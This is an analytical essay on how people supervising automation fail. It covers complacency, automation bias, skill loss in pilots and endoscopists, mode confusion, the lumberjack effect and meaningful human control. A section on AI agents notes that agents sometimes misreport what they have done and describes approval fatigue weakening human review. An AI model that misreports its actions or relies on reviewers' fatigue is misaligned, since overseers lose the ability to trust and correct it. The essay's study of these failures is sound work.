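Complacency, in this field, means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) that the regularity of a machine's performance can affect complacency more than its quality does. In a simple flight simulation, their volunteers steered, managed fuel, and supervised an automatic system meant to detect and correct engine faults, all at the same time. For some volunteers, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, either about 88% or about 56%. For the rest, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

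The volunteers with the constant system noticed only 33% of the faults that it missed, while those with the changeable system noticed 82%. People supervised poorly even when the constant system missed nearly half the faults, apparently because they settled into a fixed routine of looking. In a further experiment where supervising the system was their only task, nearly all the volunteers did it well. This kind of complacency therefore depends largely on how people divide their attention between competing tasks. An early sign is that they look at the original instruments less often.

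Looking less may not be a mistake. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a sensible operator should look only rarely at something that rarely goes wrong, and will then miss some failures even with an ideal strategy. To call an operator complacent, one would have to show that they looked less often than the best strategy requires, and few experiments do this. This is a good argument against blaming operators, but the job is still badly designed if even the best way of dividing attention misses failures that could kill someone.

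Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight and gave half of them a computer aid. The aid was usually right, and the gauges, which all the students could see, were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about two thirds of cases.

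These participants were students, and no lives were at risk. But in an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every professional pilot who received a false automatic warning of an engine fire shut down the engine. Pilots had told the experimenters that they would never do so because of that warning alone. The same group later found that two people together missed about as many unannounced events as one person. Designers therefore cannot rely on what operators say they will do, or assume that a second person will catch what the first one missed.

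Complacency and automation bias overlap, and both grow with trust in the machine. A complacent person does not look at the evidence, while a biased person may look at evidence that contradicts the machine and still follow the machine. Putting the raw data on the screen may be enough for someone who would have looked if it were easier, but it does less for someone who already has the data and discounts it.

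### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge to fade without practice. In airline pilots, mental skills seem to fade faster than manual ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and steer by hand was a little rusty but mostly intact, even in those who said they seldom practised. They had more serious trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

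Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots, and other researchers have found that hand flying suffers too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reported weaker manual flying among long-haul pilots, who make few landings, than among short-haul pilots. But Casner's result suggests that an hour of steering by hand does not refresh every skill an operator needs, and that loss of skill can stay hidden, because a pilot who flies a smooth approach may no longer know where the aircraft is.

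#### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

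Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how that rate changed when doctors who had become used to the software worked without it. Four Polish clinics introduced the software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its introduction, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

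If the software caused that fall, it is alarming that a few months were enough to affect highly experienced doctors. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could also be responsible. The workload grew after Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients were slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether busier doctors looked for less time. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck.

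In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, a higher rate than on the days without it but lower than before they ever used it. Budzyń and colleagues read this as a sign that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had already suffered. A change in the patients or working conditions that lowered detection both with and without AI would explain the result equally well.

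Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test to confirm.

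| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed reliably from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although it has a wide interval itself (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is less informative about beginners, because some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

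Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese centre that had the software in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seem to have improved. Moving between rooms presumably helped the doctors keep up their unaided skill, but the Polish doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, so this cannot explain why the results differ.

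The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) searched the medical literature and found direct evidence of such a loss of skill only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to critical letters to the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others. That description seems right. A loss as large as the Polish one now seems unlikely to be typical of experienced doctors over a period of months. Bainbridge was worried about the next generation, and nobody has yet followed doctors who trained with the software from the beginning.

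Van de Sande and colleagues also point out that some loss of skill is harmless. A doctor who lets a machine spot abnormalities in the bowel may spend more effort on exposing every fold, which may benefit patients. They regard this "skill reallocation" as unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent or wrong. Partial automation by definition requires a person to take over at such moments, so people must keep at least some of the old skill.

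### Confusion about modes

Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on the mode they are in. On 20 January 1992, the crew of an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits on the same dial meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep. The aircraft flew into a mountain and 87 people died. The crew were awake, skilled and paying attention to the approach, but they misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

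Designers create this risk when they give one control several meanings, let the system change mode by itself, and show the current mode in a small indicator. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 747-400 during a simulated flight of about an hour. The pilots looked at speed, altitude and heading much more than at the mode indicators. They often did not check that the mode they had selected was active, and often missed mode changes the system made by itself. Some looked at the indicator but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

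In 2019, Valerie Gawron compiled 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In about ten of them, someone selected the wrong mode or accidentally switched the system off. These cases show that the problem affects trained professionals, as it did the Patriot director in 2003. They don't show how often pilots make such mistakes, because nobody compiles the flights on which pilots noticed in time. The usual early sign is that an operator is surprised and asks what the system is doing or why it has just done it.

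### Better routine, worse failure

This suggests that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it stops. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation.

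They divided the work a machine can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug and pump the drug into the patient. One system counts as more automated than another if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. Few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by results, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

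| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with the amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person must resume the task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments in which the more automated system went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. In these experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no moderate amount of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

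The finding about the step from information to action has become the analysis's best-known result, but it is based on very little evidence. Judging by the correlations listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured what happened after a breakdown, and both were by members of the same team. The result is plausible given Endsley and Kiris's experiment, because people who still have to choose must also keep working out what the information means. But −0.90 is not a reliable estimate of the effect's strength.

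Automation may still do more good than harm overall despite this trade-off. Suppose a system brings a benefit *B* each time it works and an extra loss *C* each time it fails, and fails with probability *p*. It is beneficial on average as long as (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*. With one failure in a thousand uses, the extra loss would have to be more than 999 times the usual benefit before people were better off without the system. The loss can easily be that large where the usual benefit is a little less effort and a failure causes a death. Where the system also prevents deaths when it works, it may be worth having even though its supervisors respond badly to its failures.

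#### The dispute over real work

Most of the 18 experiments used students and simplified tasks, so the trade-off may not hold for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Their situation awareness rose with the amount of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the expected reduction in workload nor any harm to performance when something failed. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory tasks.

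Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised several objections. The most damaging is that the automation never failed. A valve stuck open, but the computer that guided the crew through the procedure kept working, and there is no reason why a working aid should make people worse at handling a stuck valve. Awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were, which an expert may know without knowing their current values. With only eight crews, the study could have missed a real difference. The crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

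These objections show that the nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect, but Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect holds in control rooms remains open. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* gives the critics some further support. It reports that in a simulation of railway signalling, the highest level of automation gave the lowest workload in both normal and disrupted running, and the most consistent performance. Disruption on a railway is again not the same as a failure of the automation, but it is a large part of what signallers deal with. Perhaps a well-designed system with trained operators avoids most of the trade-off as long as the machine keeps working.

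Newer experiments support parts of the pattern and complicate it. In *Impact of automation levels in different information processing* (2026), automating more of the gathering and analysis of information improved performance. Automating more of the deciding and acting also improved performance and reduced workload, but it lowered situation awareness, much as Onnasch and colleagues would predict. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), volunteers controlled simulated air traffic with help from a more advanced form of automation and a simpler one that only highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. When the advanced automation failed, the highlighting helped if it still worked. When both failed, people were worse at noticing the problem, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention.

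Tools that only present information can also be unsafe, because people who use a display that highlights some things learn to ignore the rest. Designers can reasonably treat the lumberjack effect as a strong reason to test what people do when the automation fails, and to be especially careful once the system starts to choose actions. But the evidence is too limited to predict how a particular trained crew will perform.

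### The same mechanisms with AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands, often asking its user to approve some of them. Its user is in much the same position as other supervisors of partial automation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using such agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence comes from other people's studies and reports rather than an experiment of their own, and it is stronger for some of the mechanisms than for others.

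Attention and complacency problems have a clear counterpart in "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This seems closer to Wolfe's luggage screening than to Mackworth's clock, because the user is busy instead of idle. Most of Wolfe's pictures contained nothing, and people learned to say so quickly. Automation bias appears too. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. It also describes programmers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which is a fair description of lost situation awareness.

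The evidence for loss of skill is weaker. It includes self-reports and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people can still do the work unaided. Mode confusion has at best a partial counterpart in the use of AI agents. Agents sometimes misreport what they have done, which leaves their users with a wrong picture of the system. But the pilots whom Sarter and colleagues studied could have read the correct mode on the panel, while an agent's user may have no accurate display to consult.

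Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that an ordinary autopilot does not pose. Developers often train AI systems on their users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may make the output more fluent and easier to skim, which would tire or lull users further. This loop is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the whole of it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts. That makes supervising an agent harder, but people might still learn to do it. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, 2026) gives a better reason for caution. Researchers established the classic effects, including the lumberjack effect, in trained operators doing well-defined jobs, whereas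 nearly a billion people now use generative AI for almost anything, mostly without training. For them, the effects could be worse or take a different form. However, many users of agents can stop the machine and take an hour to think, which drivers and air-defence crews cannot do.

### Early signs

The table lists signs that people can no longer do their part, which a designer or supervisor can look for before an accident happens. It also lists conditions that tend to make each problem worse.

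| Mechanism | Early sign | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Slower responses, then missed events | Long watches without a break; very rare events |
| Loss of situation awareness | The person can report current readings but not what they mean or what comes next | A machine that chooses and acts by itself; other tasks competing for attention |
| Complacency | Fewer looks at the original instruments; less time on each check while approvals stay as frequent | Long, steady reliability; several tasks at once |
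| Automation bias | The person rarely overrules the machine, even when other evidence contradicts it | Advice that is usually right; evidence that is hard to find or slow to check |
| Loss of skill | Worse results with the machine switched off, especially in planning and diagnosis | Little unaided practice; learning the job with the machine from the start |
| Mode confusion | Surprise at what the machine does; mode settings that nobody checks | One control with several meanings; automatic mode changes; small indicators |

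## Dividing the work between person and machine

Once designers have decided that a person must keep some function, they have to arrange the work so that a person can perform it. What people can do in a rare emergency depends largely on what they do during routine operation, and telling drivers that they remain responsible does not give them anything to do between emergencies.

### Four stages of a task

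*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) introduced the four stages that Onnasch and colleagues later used: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can choose separately for each stage whether the machine does all, some or none of the work. A reversing camera gathers information and leaves the rest to the driver. A navigation system also analyses the traffic and proposes a route, but the driver decides whether to take it. With simple cruise control, the driver chooses a speed and the machine maintains it.

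Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge each way of dividing the work mainly by its effect on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and only then by how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. When a judgement must stay with a person, these criteria favour machines that gather and analyse information over machines that decide. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined weakly support this preference.

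The stages don't describe when the machine acts or for how long, however. Automatic lane centring and automatic emergency braking both cover all four stages, but they affect the driver very differently, because lane centring works for hours while the driver watches and emergency braking takes over for about a second during ordinary driving. A designer therefore has to specify who does what at each moment, as well as which stages the machine covers.

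### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person does | What keeps the person engaged | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts and the person supervises (hands-free motorway driving) | Watches, and intervenes when something goes wrong | Little in the task itself | The person misses a rare error |
| The person acts and the machine guards (automatic emergency braking) | Performs the whole task | The task | The guard misses a danger or reacts to one that isn't there |
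| Both act at once (a steering wheel that both can turn) | Steers all the time, with or against the machine's force | Continuous physical involvement | The two pull in different directions, or the person leaves the work to the machine |
| Control alternates (an airline pilot who flies some approaches by hand) | Performs the whole task some of the time | Regular practice | A handover goes wrong, or the practice is too little or of the wrong kind |
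| The machine acts alone within limits a person set (a driverless taxi, a ship's gun) | Decides beforehand where, when and for what purpose it may run | Planning; nobody has to pay attention while it runs | The limits do not fit the situation, or the situation changes |

Many systems combine several of these arrangements. The Ford in San Antonio had a supervising driver and a collision-avoidance system as a guard, and neither stopped the car. A second safeguard adds little unless it works when the first one fails.

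### Supervision and the errors nobody catches

Making a machine more reliable can make the combined system less safe if the person supervising it pays less attention. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and its driver misses 0.1% of these errors, so that one goes uncaught every 1,000,000 km. Engineers then improve the car so that it makes an error only every 10,000 km. The driver, who now has little to correct, pays less attention and misses 2% of the errors. An error now goes uncaught every 500,000 km, twice as often as before.

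| | Distance between the car's errors | Share the driver misses | Distance between uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 1,000 km | 0.1% | 1,000,000 km |
| Better car, less attentive driver | 10,000 km | 2% | 500,000 km |
| Better car, break-even | 10,000 km | 1% | 1,000,000 km |
| Better car, no driver | 10,000 km | 100% | 10,000 km |

The better car has made the combination of car and driver half as safe. If *d* is the distance between the car's errors and *m* is the share that the driver misses, the distance between uncaught errors is *d*/*m*. With the better car, the combination is as safe as before when 10,000/*m* = 1,000,000, so *m* = 0.01, or 1%. If a car goes *k* times as far between errors, safety improves only if *m* rises by less than a factor of *k*.

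Real drivers may not get worse so quickly. In Wolfe's luggage experiment, the miss rate less than doubled when tools appeared in one picture in a hundred instead of one in ten, so the volunteers missed fewer tools in total. But the volunteers had to answer for every picture, whereas a driver may stop looking at the road altogether. A driver who starts from a miss rate of 0.1% also has much more room to get worse than the volunteers did.

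Taking the driver out of the better car would be a mistake, because the driver still catches 98% of its errors. Removing the driver becomes safer when the car alone travels further between dangerous errors than the car and driver do together. In the example, the car alone would have to travel more than 500,000 km between dangerous errors, which is over 50 times as far as it does now. A car that can stop safely by itself may reach that distance sooner, because some of its errors would no longer be dangerous.

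Drivers can also cause errors, for example by swerving when the car was right. If the driver causes a dangerous error every *A* km, removing the driver is safer when 1/*A* is greater than (1 − *m*)/*d*. For the better car, only a very bad driver would meet this condition, by causing more than one dangerous error per 10,200 km or so. But suppose the car errs only once in 10 million km and the driver has become so inattentive that they miss half of its errors. Removing the driver is then safer if they cause more than one dangerous error per 20 million km. A supervisor is therefore most valuable while the machine is still poor, and the most worrying period is Hawley's "dangerous middle ground", before the machine can work alone.

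### A machine that guards

If the person performs the task and the machine intervenes only to prevent an accident, the person has no reason to stop paying attention. Automatic emergency braking may wait until a collision is less than a second away. Hardly any driver would keep a foot on the accelerator and trust the car to brake, so the system adds protection without taking work away from the driver. In Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*, IIHS president David Harkey also distinguishes such systems from partial automation, which he calls "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The institute classes emergency braking as crash avoidance.

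Leaving part of the driving to drivers may be enough to hold their attention. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Volvo S90 were less likely to be disengaged when using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering, than when driving entirely by hand. With Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers, they were more likely to be disengaged than when driving by hand. This suggests that steering, which requires constant small corrections, keeps drivers more engaged than managing speed does.

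Guards can also help with work that requires judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating the checks of an AI agent's work that need no judgement, so that the human reviewer can save attention for the rest. However, a guard doesn't relieve anyone of the task, so it offers little to a commuter who wants a rest or an air-defence crew facing more missiles than it can handle by hand.

### Steering together

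In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing control, in which a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, in which they take turns. A car's computer can share steering with the driver by applying a gentle force to the wheel, towards its planned path. The driver feels the force and either goes along with it or pushes back. Engineers call this haptic (touch-based) shared control.

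In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated whether sharing control between driver and machine is a good idea. Abbink argued that drivers who must keep steering stay alert, keep their skill and can feel what the machine is about to do. He cited a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which the car's sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared the steering stayed on the road, while all those who had left it to the automation ran off.

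Shared control seems to help a little in other emergencies. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating signals for drivers, reports an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with shared control and 21.2% with manual steering.

De Winter replied that the everyday gains are tiny and that the driver remains a source of error. In one simulator study, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. His best evidence comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. De Winter assumed that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. From the experiment's crash rates, he then calculated the expected number of collisions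 per 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers in the emergency | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| The automation alone | 10 |
| Both, with strong force from the automation | 55 |
| Both, with weak force from the automation | 228 |

In this case, the driver's contribution does more harm than good. But the figures support a narrower conclusion than de Winter's. A system that takes over briefly to avoid a pedestrian is a guard, and the driver has been driving until then. The experiment therefore shows that a good guard should be able to overrule the driver in an emergency, but it gives no reason to let the machine steer for an hour while the driver watches.

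Petermeijer proposed a compromise, which the three present as a hypothesis. Trading control would suit simple, structured surroundings where the car can bring itself to safety. Sharing control would suit moderately complex surroundings where nobody can predict exactly when the automation will fail. Drivers should steer by themselves in the most complex surroundings, such as a crowded city centre. Petermeijer also warned that a driver could keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else, and that there was little evidence on whether this happens.

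Some cars already allow a mild form of sharing, in which lane centring stays on while the driver adjusts the steering. Other cars switch lane centring off when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners, who imagined situations such as passing a weaving truck. Owners of cars that allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey did not observe how owners drove, and people who like to steer may choose different cars. But switching off lane centring whenever the driver steers does seem likely to teach drivers to keep their hands off the wheel.

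How the car responds to the driver also affects the driver's sense of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. On each automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into their path without warning. On some runs the driver and car steered together, and on others the car gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied a small force. The more the driver and car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood what they wanted. Drivers said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they intended increased it.

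The participants were young people from a university community, and George and colleagues regard the results as preliminary. The car also failed on every run of less than two minutes, and the experimenters had warned that it might. The study therefore shows how it feels to correct a machine that often errs, but it provides little evidence about drivers whose car has not made a mistake for months.

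### Taking turns

When control alternates, the person performs the whole task often enough to remain able to do it. The turns can follow a fixed schedule, or a computer can set them in response to the situation. Researchers call the second version adaptive automation, and *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces its origins. An adaptive system in a car might, for example, return the steering to a driver who seems distracted. This would give the driver something to do, but it would also hand over control when the driver is least ready for it. A fixed schedule of practice in easy conditions avoids this danger.

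The main problem with practice is that it takes time and seems to bring no benefit while the machine works. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) modelled an organisation in which people and an automatic checker look for errors together. The organisation chooses how much staff practice to fund, and pays for part or all of the harm from errors its staff miss. A better checker makes human skill less useful on ordinary days, so the organisation funds less practice.

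| | Errors found while the checker works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These results come from a model with chosen numbers, not from measurements. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because doing so lowers the average cost, so the loss does not depend on anyone being complacent. An organisation that needs people to cope when the machine fails therefore has to make that a separate requirement, since minimising the average cost will not produce it.

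Training people after the failure comes too late. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. Their existing skill must therefore last through three periods of loss. If the task needs a skill level of 1, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

Some regulators already require practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Some evidence supports regulating how recently people have practiced. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience.

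Such rules measure practice in hours or landings, which are easy to record, but three more landings would not necessarily restore the mental skills that the pilots in Casner's study lacked. Practice has to include the thinking the person will need when the machine fails. Drivers of partly automated cars have no comparable rule.

### Whether the person really has control

A division of work may keep someone busy without giving them control over what matters. The demand for "meaningful human control", which began in the debate about autonomous weapons, is that people understand and influence a system enough to direct what it does and answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

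*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed to do this. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and its good results concealed that it was relying on the wrong fact. If someone had shown it a husky in the snow, it would have classified the dog as a wolf.

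*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The condition fails because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its effects.

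These conditions explain why a person can supervise a machine without really controlling it. A driver who has learned to trust a car too much accepts responsibility without understanding the car. The conditions also allow remedies other than a better driver or a smarter machine. If a vehicle cannot interact safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane so that the situations it handles badly no longer arise.

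The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should respond to, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. A car that will not exceed the speed limit responds to the legislature's reasons and ignores those of a driver who is late. Most people would accept that, but someone has to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can check whether a system responds to them. The condition also sets no numerical threshold for how much tracking is enough. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which is sensible but makes a threshold harder to set.

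#### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do offer a number. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know everything the machine has sensed, concluded and selected. Whatever remains must come from the person. Their measure uses entropy, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Z* is the final action and *Y* stands for all the machine's variables, the person's share is:

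*Resp*(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains when *Y* is known. If the person makes the final decision, the final action is the person's choice *X*, and the share is *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

Suppose a computer labels half of all radar contacts as hostile and an operator decides whether to fire. An operator who always follows the label has a share of 0, despite pressing the button every time. If the operator instead departs from the label in one case in ten, equally often in each direction, the operator still fires at half the contacts, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the label is known is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. With one departure in a hundred, the share falls to 8%.

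The share doesn't measure the percentage of decisions a person makes or how good their judgement is. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a rational operator who has some independent information and knows how good the machine is. They find that the share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. The operator is right to defer to such a machine, but then contributes little, so it would be misleading to call that person the safeguard.

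They also found that an operator in the loop and one on the loop can have the same share, because both can combine the same information and reach the same decision. The labels are therefore not a reliable guide to the operator's share. However, the model leaves out time, and the two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator is too slow to respond.

The measure averages over many events in a stable system, so it suits a designer comparing two arrangements better than a court examining one crash. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for a single past event. The practical lesson for designers is to give people information the machine does not have, because a second person looking at the same processed picture adds little, however attentive they are.

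### Control through limits set in advance

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that someone who sets a machine's limits and then leaves it alone can still be in control of it. This question matters for driverless taxis and for weapons that nobody can recall. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of the room without watching the heating switch on and off. In the same way, a commander can decide when and where a weapon may operate and what may count as a target. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop.

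People can make up for a machine's weaknesses by limiting where and when it is used. One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be present at the moment of action, but they disagree with Wood about tracking, their condition that a system must respond to moral reasons. Wood objects that a thermostat responds to no moral reasons. It will not take into account a visiting colleague who falls ill in the cold, yet the owner still controls it and is to blame for forgetting to turn it up. This objection works against anyone who expects the device itself to respond to moral reasons, but Santoni de Sio and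 van den Hoven apply their condition to the whole system, including its operators. If the owner thinks of the visitor and turns up the heating, the whole system responds as it should.

Wood's account also seems too generous. He holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it criminally. The shooter chose to fire and is to blame, but if that is enough for meaningful control, then requiring such control does very little to protect the people below. Elsewhere Wood requires users to be able to foresee reasonably well what their system will do, which the blind shooter cannot.

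*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control more strictly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the ability to change the goals. The blind shooter achieves nothing reliably. A person who sets good limits may reliably achieve a goal but can no longer change it once the machine is running, so the limits must remain right until the machine stops.

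How long the limits a person sets for a machine are likely to fit depends on the surroundings. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each minute that something happens which would have made the person choose different limits, such as a bus arriving. The chance that the limits still fit is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, after ten minutes, but only 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, after two hours. Limits can therefore give the person control over a short task in a place that changes slowly, as long as the machine cannot exceed them and stops by itself. On a long task in a busy place, the person is only guessing that they will still fit. The limits stay good enough for longer if an operator can call the machine back or if the machine stops when conditions change, as a driverless taxi does when it pulls over in heavy snow.

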